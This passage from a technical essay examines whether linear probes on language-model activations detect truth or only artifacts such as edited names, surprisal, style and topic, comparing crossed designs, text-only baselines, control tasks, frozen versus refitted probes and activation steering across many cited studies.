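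The rate of these errors varies by topic. Semnani and colleagues report 17.7% for history articles and 5.6% for mathematics, though both figures exceed the overall 3.3%, so only the contrast between topics is safe to use. Numerical discrepancies make up 54.7% of the contradictions in the dataset, and 42% of those are off by one, often in a year. If the true passages came from all over Wikipedia, a probe could do fairly well by detecting history articles with dates in them. The signal for truth may also differ by topic. Haller and colleagues found that it was more robust to rewording in marketing and sociology than in history. To address both problems, the true passages should cover the same topics and have the same types of answer. Even then, a model may not have learned whether a dukedom dates from 1515 or 1516.

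An advantage of outdated text is that it was usually true when written, so its details fit together. But it tends to mention earlier dates, and its falsehood depends on events that may be missing from the model's training data. The first changes that Ouyang and colleagues collected took place between June and July 2024. For a model trained on earlier data, the outdated sentence agrees with what the model learned and the true sentence contradicts it.

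A passage's truth can change even when its text doesn't. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) took 50 recommendations or rules that official sources had since replaced. They showed models the same text with two evaluation dates, one while it was still valid and one after it had been replaced. For example, a passage saying that US courts defer to federal agencies under the *Chevron* doctrine is right in 2023 and wrong in 2025, because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. Style, topic and rare names can't distinguish the two versions, but the date can, so a truth probe would also need passages about the new rules, which are false at the earlier date and true at the later one.

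Models may not infer from a date that a passage is out of date. Ahmed and colleagues found that changing only the date had little effect on models' answers. When the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. If a probe gives both dates the same score, the reason may be that the model did not make this inference.

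Common misconceptions are useful as probable falsehoods because many people have written them down. TruthfulQA, one of the datasets that Haller and colleagues used, consists of questions that tend to elicit them. However, a model may have learned a misconception as fact. Style can also be a problem because people repeat misconceptions more in forum posts than in encyclopedias, so the true passages should include forum posts that get the same fact right. An article that mentions a misconception to reject it belongs with the true passages.

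Models often give wrong answers on their own, and the eight tested in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* answered between 44% and 76% of PopQA questions incorrectly. The two passages about *The Cardinal*, one wrongly crediting Martin Ransohoff and the other correctly crediting Otto Preminger, can fill the two unedited cells. ChatGPT wrote both in a similar style, and neither is an edited copy of the other. Swapping the names would fill the edited cells, but the edited passage crediting Preminger would also wrongly call him a co-founder of the company behind *The Addams Family*.

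If the model has stored the wrong producer, though, its activations may contain nothing that lets a probe find the right one. A high score for the Ransohoff passage is then a sign of the model's ignorance, not of edit detection. Some of these beliefs are also weak, since the models changed their answers on 2.3% to 16.6% of PopQA questions when shown their own explanations as evidence.

Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used human-written passages to contradict a model's mistakes. In their example, the model answers that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, and the passage contains the correct answer, cholera. They asked each question without the passage, then discarded answers that were correct or that the passage supported. This left 6,916 of 12,836 Natural Questions examples for Llama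 2 7B, but only 1,185 of 7,785 TriviaQA examples for Mixtral, a stronger model.

Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in at most 3.4% of cases on any dataset. Longpre and colleagues' models had reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on NewsQA. This doesn't prove that the edits caused the resistance, because the models differed and a mistaken belief may be easier to dislodge than a correct one. Still, the passages that Kortukov and colleagues selected are true and unedited but contradict the model, so a probe for conflict should respond to them and a probe for edits should not.

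### Calculating the effects

Let $s_{TU}$ be a probe's average score for true unedited passages, $s_{FE}$ its average for false edited ones, and so on. Three quantities summarize the four averages:

$$\text{truth effect} = \frac{(s_{TU} + s_{TE}) - (s_{FU} + s_{FE})}{2}$$

$$\text{edit effect} = \frac{(s_{TU} + s_{FU}) - (s_{TE} + s_{FE})}{2}$$

$$\text{interaction} = (s_{TU} - s_{FU}) - (s_{TE} - s_{FE})$$

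The truth effect is how much higher the probe scores true passages than false ones, averaged over edited and unedited text. The edit effect is how much higher it scores unedited passages than edited ones. The interaction is how much smaller the gap between true and false passages is in edited text than in unedited text.

Here are invented scores for three probes on the passages about Australia. The scores are values of $w \cdot x + b$, not probabilities, because converting them to probabilities shrinks differences near 0 and 1 and can create an interaction where the original scores have none.

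| | Truth probe | Edit probe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unedited (encyclopedia, Canberra) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| False unedited (blog, Sydney) | −1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| True edited (blog, Canberra) | 1.9 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| False edited (encyclopedia, Sydney) | −2.1 | −2.1 | −1.5 |
| **Truth effect** | 4.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **Edit effect** | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| **Interaction** | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The usual dataset contains only the two encyclopedia passages, on which the truth probe and the edit probe have identical scores. The blog passages separate them completely. The mixture does contain information about truth, but it gives the false blog post a higher score than the corrected one, so it would mislead anyone who used it on a mix of edited and unedited text. (The toy model's probe, with average scores of 5, 3, −3 and −5, has a truth effect of 2, an edit effect of 8 and no interaction.)

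The mixture's interaction has two possible explanations. Editing may weaken the truth signal, since true and false differ by 2.0 in unedited text and only 1.0 in edited text. Or the probe may prefer encyclopedias. Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{interaction} = (s_{TU} + s_{FE}) - (s_{FU} + s_{TE})$$

and in this layout the left bracket holds both encyclopedia passages and the right bracket both blog passages. An interaction of 1.0 is what one would see if the probe scored encyclopedia text 0.5 higher than blog text, whatever its truth. Adding unedited blog posts that are true would help to distinguish the two explanations.

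In a design that relies on aliases, the source effect can distort the measured effects of both truth and editing. If the true edited passage is a reworded encyclopedia entry instead of a corrected blog post, only the false unedited passage comes from the blog. If blog style lowers scores by 2, the edit probe's average for false unedited passages falls from 1.9 to −0.1. Its truth effect then rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and its edit effect falls from 4.0 to 3.0, so a probe that responds only to edits and style appears to detect truth to some extent.

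One fact can't establish any of these patterns, so the averages should cover many facts. The passages must also be reasonably independent. In one of Han and colleagues' datasets, 76% of the 436 records belonged to a single group linked by shared documents. They recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole groups, and when they did this, the dataset had too little independent evidence for a firm conclusion.

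### When a true edit is weaker than a false one

An alias often shares a word with the original name and always refers to the right entity, so it may be a much smaller disturbance than a random substitute. Suppose a model gives "Saint Peter" a surprisal of 3, "Simon Peter" 6 and "Mary Quant" 15, and that the answer in an unedited false passage also has a surprisal of 3 (all invented). A probe that measures nothing but surprisal, with lower surprisal giving a higher score, would have these averages:

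| | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| True | −3 | −6 |
| False | −3 | −15 |

The probe's truth effect is 4.5, its edit effect is 7.5 and its interaction is −9. The truth effect comes entirely from the difference between a mild edit and a severe one. The unedited passages show this here, because the probe scores the true and false ones the same. With real data this could be harder to see, since naturally false passages also differ from true ones in ways other than truth.

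Researchers should therefore compare the edited cells on the surprisal of the inserted name, the surprisal of the text after it, and fluency before fitting a probe. Human fluency ratings aren't enough. Longpre and colleagues' graders found alias edits and corpus substitutions about equally fluent, but the inserted names may still differ greatly in surprisal. An obscure alias such as "Petrus" might even have higher surprisal than a famous wrong name. Edits that correct a false passage can have too little surprisal to match false edits, because a model trained on the capital of Australia is likely to give "Canberra" a high probability.

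Swaps between true statements may come closest to editing true and false passages alike, provided the substitutes for both are chosen by the same rule. Han and colleagues asked three language models whether individual passages read naturally. Replacing a name lowered the average probability of a "yes" by 0.50 to 0.60, but two versions with different substitutes chosen by the same rule differed by at most 0.011.

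Keeping only facts that the model gets right doesn't control for differences in fluency. When Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the truth signal still weakened as the wording became more unusual. A clumsily edited cell could therefore show a smaller truth effect even when the model gets the facts right.

Supposedly harmless edits need as much checking as harmful ones. In 125 of 463 candidates from MuSiQue, the edit meant to keep the chain intact also changed the passage's word overlap with the question. Han and colleagues' automatic checks caught these cases. Without the checks, some of the edit effect would have been a response to relevance.

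## Testing whether a trained probe detects edits

A crossed design isn't always possible. A researcher may have only someone else's trained probe, or a published dataset of originals and swapped copies that would take months to rebuild. She can still compare the probe with simpler classifiers, try it on other text, or use it to change the model's answers.

### Classifiers that see only the text

If a classifier without access to the model's activations separates the passages as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the model represents truth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, made this kind of comparison for hallucination detection methods. They tested 22 methods on six datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, and a few of them on two of the datasets with 11 other models.

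Their text-only score measures word overlap between the wrong answer and the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. Here it is compared with two probes on Llama 3.3 70B. DRIFT, their own probe, uses changes in activations between upper layers, and SAPLMA is a version of Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe.

| Dataset | Answers | Word overlap | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Supplied in the prompt | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
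| Legal | Supplied in the prompt | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| MedHallu | Supplied in the prompt | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied in the prompt | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| HaluBench | Freely generated | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | Freely generated | Not reported | 0.47 | 0.46 |

On HaluEval, six of the 22 methods scored at least 0.86, one scored 0.69, and the other 15 were near chance. On HaluBench, seven methods scored at least 0.80, including SAPLMA, which had failed on HaluEval. On RAGTruth, 19 of the 21 applicable methods scored between 0.46 and 0.57. (Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that no method beat chance there, but their results list one at 0.78.)

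They also say that word overlap performs at chance, about 0.50, on freely generated answers. Their detailed results don't support this, since they give 0.77 for HaluBench and nothing for RAGTruth. Repeating the HaluEval test with answers the model generated freely provides better evidence of an artifact, because DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. However, the model's own errors may be harder to detect than the supplied ones, so losing the wording cue may not explain the whole drop.

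Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a method as explained by surface text if its AUROC comes within 0.05 of the word-overlap score, but similar AUROCs don't show that two methods use the same signal. In the toy model, a probe that responds only to truth and one that responds only to edits would have the same AUROC if the two signals were equally strong. Comparing the probe's mistakes with those of the word-overlap score would be more informative. If the probe still ranks passages correctly where the word-overlap score gets them wrong, it must be using something else as well.

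The word-overlap score also relies on the reference answer, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The equivalent for a dataset of swapped names would be to compare each passage with its original. That comparison would find every edit, including those nobody could notice without the original, so its perfect score wouldn't show which cues a probe could use.

A fairer baseline uses only the probe's passages, labels and split into training and test data. Garg tested word-count classifiers of this kind on Marks and Tegmark's statements. They were near chance on most of the datasets but 97% to 99% accurate on two that compare numbers, so a probe's success when trained and tested on either of those two is little evidence that it detects more than the wording.

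Garg then trained the word-count classifier on the two number datasets together and tested it on Spanish translations, where it was 49% accurate. Marks and Tegmark's probes were 97% accurate on the same transfer. Garg expresses the advantage as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}} = \frac{0.97 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.94$$

Word counts alone clearly can't explain that result, but a failed word-count baseline still leaves surprise and incoherence as possibilities.

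Small advantages over such a baseline also need careful interpretation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) subtracts the strongest text-only baseline from the probe's peak accuracy, which overstates the probe's advantage if the peak comes from picking the best layer on the test data. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which studied probes for answers that flatter or agree with the user, a word-count classifier came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes in Gemma 3 12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper concludes that the probes must capture at least some structure that the text alone doesn't reveal. But the model computes its activations from the text, so a text classifier that uses word order might match the probes.

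### Surprisal as a baseline

Surprisal covers much of what word counts miss. For a dataset of swapped names, the test could go as follows.

1. Run the probed model over each passage. Record the surprisal of the answer's first mention, and the average and highest surprisal in the text after it.
2. Record how certain the model was just before the name. *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) uses the entropy of the model's prediction and the gap between its two most probable tokens. A surprising name is a stronger sign of a swap if the model was confident of a different one.
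3. Train a classifier on these numbers, with the probe's labels and data split.
4. Add the probe's score as another input, retrain the classifier on held-out scores, and measure the improvement.

If the improvement is near zero, surprisal alone can explain the probe's success on this dataset. A large improvement is evidence that the probe measures more than surprisal, but the probe could still be detecting edits through a type mismatch or another trace that probability doesn't capture.

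Adding the score in step 4 is better than subtracting one AUROC from another, because the difference doesn't show whether the probe and surprisal make the same mistakes. Suppose surprisal alone gives 0.90 and the probe alone gives 0.91 (invented numbers). If combining them gives 0.91, the probe adds almost nothing, but if it gives 0.98, the probe has a good deal of information that surprisal lacks.

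Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, developed this idea for whole activation vectors. With $B$ for the baseline features and $h$ for the activations, they compute

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Perf}([B; h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where Perf is a probe's performance and the zeros take the place of the activations. In RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, information about parts of speech seemed to fade in later layers. After they conditioned on the model's input layer, the information that this layer did *not* supply turned out to persist much deeper. Their method fits new probes, however, so it measures what the activations contain. Someone who wants to know about an existing probe should add its score instead.

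The choice of baseline features can change the conclusion. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations early in a model's reasoning predict a correct answer. Once the baseline included question difficulty, the activations added little to predictions across questions, though they could still separate two answers to the same question. When the edits swap names, the baseline should also include topic and answer type.

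Another option is to remove the unwanted variable from the activations before fitting a probe. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) does this for prompt length by fitting a linear regression from length to each of 2,560 activation dimensions and keeping only the residuals. The same method could be used for surprisal, but it would leave nonlinear traces in the activations.

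Removing surprisal could also remove some of the truth signal, as matching on probability does, because surprisal partly reflects what the model has learned about the world. This is true even of surprisal on the text after the name. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a toy world in which neighboring statements tend to be true or false together. A model trained on such text predicts later statements better if it infers early on whether the text is truthful. A probe that adds nothing beyond surprisal may therefore still be responding to truth.

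Comparing a probe with surprisal is more useful on new data, where surprisal does not track the intended property. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, sampled 50,000 sentences and damaged them by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a probe to separate the damaged sentences from the originals, then compared it with the probability the model gave each sentence. The probe generally did better than probability on linguists' collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but it did worse on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility.

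A probe that only measured probability would have matched surprisal on both. This one evidently learned something closer to grammar, although its training data contained only originals and edits. A truth probe's results would be equally convincing if it detected unedited falsehoods better than surprisal does, and if its scores changed less than surprisal in response to clumsy edits that keep a passage true.

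### Control tasks with random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) address a different failure, in which the probe learns the task by itself. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging. For the control task, they give every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might always count as a verb. Nothing about language predicts these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognizing individual words and memorizing their tags. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

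| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network can also learn nearly any tags it is trained on. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the activations.

For swapped passages, a comparable control would give each answer a random label. For example, every passage naming Germany might count as "true" and every passage naming Taiwan as "false", regardless of the facts. A probe that does well on this control can identify names and memorize their labels. Low selectivity would be a reason to suspect that the probe had memorized which names usually appear as substitutes.

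High selectivity is not evidence that a probe detects truth rather than edits. Suppose one probe detects only truth and another detects only edits, and both are 99% accurate on the usual dataset. With random labels, both fall to about 50%, so both have a selectivity of about 49 points. Random labels are unrelated to every property of the text, so they can't show which property a probe was using.

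High selectivity means that the activations encode something that predicts the label, but in a substitution dataset that could be the edit rather than the target property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, overlooks this possibility and treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

The method has critics even as a test for memorization. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one random tag per word makes the control trivial and unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.48% on random tags. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe rather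 than the representation.

A control can be more informative if researchers design it around a suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, which kept the relationship between position and label but removed any other relationship between the activations and their labels. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

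The same control would work for surprisal. In the earlier example with five surprisal bins, a researcher could shuffle the labels within each bin. A probe that detected only the bin would still reach an AUROC of 0.92 with the shuffled labels, so a real probe would have to do clearly better than that.

A shuffled-label control couldn't show whether a probe detects edits. In the usual dataset, the edited passages are the false ones and the originals are the true ones, so shuffling labels within either group changes nothing. The control task would be identical to the real one, and every probe would have zero selectivity.

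### Frozen and refitted probes

On new text, researchers can use either a *frozen* probe, which keeps its weights, offset, layer and token position, or a *refitted* probe, which learns new weights from that text.

Jayabahu shows how much the choice can matter. He tested Llama 3.1 8B with 15 instructions for dealing with rivals in the game about the secret bit, and fitted a truth probe on ally trials under one of them. Across the other 14 instructions, this frozen probe had AUROCs of 0.875 to 1.000 on rival trials, while probes refitted on ally trials under each instruction had AUROCs of 0.080 to 1.000. The widest gap under a single instruction is the one mentioned earlier, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials.

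The frozen score shows that the old direction still worked under this instruction, so the low refitted score came from what the new probe had learned. A reader who saw only the refitted scores might wrongly conclude that the instruction had changed how the model represents truth. Refitting probes on several substitution datasets could lead to the same mistake, because each dataset has its own mixture of odd names, wrong types and leftovers.

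To learn what an existing probe detects, a researcher should freeze it and test it on edited passages that are true and unedited passages that are false. Refitting the probe suits a different question, such as whether a model's activations still separate true from false statements after rewording, which Haller and colleagues studied.

If a probe detects edits, it should give low truth scores to aliases and corrected passages, and high scores to unedited falsehoods. High scores on unedited falsehoods are more convincing evidence if a refitted probe can find those falsehoods, because this shows the activations contained a usable signal. The probes that CH-Wang and colleagues trained on edited restaurant descriptions fit this pattern. If a frozen probe instead gave high scores to true edits and low scores to natural falsehoods, that would be strong evidence against edit detection.

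Failure on both kinds of text is harder to interpret, because a probe can fail on a new task even when its training data separated truth from the prescribed answer. Jayabahu fitted probes on ally and rival trials together, froze them, and applied them to the version of the game where the model has to infer the bit. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

A probe can also succeed on new text without detecting falsehood, if the false passages in that text are again the edited ones. For example, a probe that learned to detect edits from swapped Natural Questions passages should work on swapped TriviaQA passages.

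Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, demonstrated this problem with two properties that usually agree, whether a model's answer is correct and whether the model later judges it correct. Lu tested four models on mathematics and questions about films, using cases where the two properties disagreed. In all eight transfers between the two subjects, probes fitted only to distinguish correct from incorrect answers tended to score wrong answers that the model judged correct higher than right answers it judged incorrect. In a related analysis, Lu separated the two properties during fitting and found that the direction for the model's judgment transferred better than the direction for correctness, even after controlling for the answer's probability and length.

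The new text should therefore change the suspected cue. Li and Kim did this with grammar probes, which they trained on plausible sentences and tested on implausible ones. On average, the probes were only 1.06 percentage points less accurate on the implausible sentences than on matching plausible ones, so plausibility contributed little to their accuracy.

### Training on many datasets

If each dataset has different accidental cues, training on many of them at once should favor whatever they have in common. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested this on Llama 2 7B. A logistic probe trained on TruthfulQA alone was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets. They then trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which came from three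 kinds of task missing from the training data.

| Method | Average accuracy on the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on TruthfulQA | 54.4% |
| Difference of means, trained on TruthfulQA | 50.7% |
| Logistic regression, trained on 41 datasets | 69.2% |
| Difference of means, trained on 41 datasets | 70.5% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |

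The variety of datasets mattered much more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. We would expect this if the extra datasets canceled out each other's peculiarities. It is evidence against the probe relying on a cue found in only one dataset, such as a particular template.

A probe could still transfer to new datasets by using a cue that all the datasets share. Liu and colleagues picked wrong options at random for multiple-choice questions and randomly replaced attributes in one set of restaurant descriptions. For most of the remaining text, including the question-answering datasets used in testing, GPT-4 wrote convincing false answers, while the correct answers came from the original datasets. The probe could therefore be detecting GPT-4's style or a poor fit between question and answer. The probability baseline scored 60.9%, which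 suggests that surprisal isn't the whole explanation, but the baseline needs a cutoff, which Liu and colleagues had to choose on a different task. AUROC would have been a fairer comparison because it doesn't require a cutoff.

Adding 40 more substitution datasets would be the worst way to apply this approach to swapped names, because each one would train the probe to classify edited passages as false.

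### Changing the activations

None of these tests shows whether the model *uses* the information that a probe detects. To test this, researchers can shift the activations along the probe's direction, as Marks and Tegmark did. If the shift changes the model's true-or-false answers and equally large shifts in random directions do not, then something along the probe's direction influences the answers.

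Even if intervening on a probe's direction changes the model's answers, the direction might still represent surprise. Improbable statements are often false, so a model could use surprise as evidence when it judges a claim. Making a statement seem less surprising would then push the answer toward "true". Marks and Tegmark's direction for likely text did change the model's verdicts on false statements. A successful intervention is therefore good evidence that a probe's direction affects the model's answers, but weak evidence that it represents truth.

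A larger effect from shifting activations also doesn't show that a direction is better at detecting the bit. Jayabahu shifted activations in one of his models on rival trials where the bit was 1. Shifts along the direction from ally trials alone moved the share of truthful answers between 16% and 93%, while shifts along the direction from both kinds of trial, which was better at detecting the bit, moved it only between 37% and 52%. Each shift was also the same on every trial, so it could have made the model favor one answer without changing what the model represented about the bit.

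A more informative experiment would use statements for which surprise and falsehood predict opposite changes, such as the improbable but true "The city of Paris is not in Peru". Making that statement seem less surprising should push the model's answer further toward "true", while making it seem false should push it toward "false". A researcher could add the direction that a swap-trained probe associates with unedited text and compare the result with that of adding a surprisal direction of the same length. But similar effects wouldn't show whether the probe had learned surprise or the model uses surprise to judge truth.
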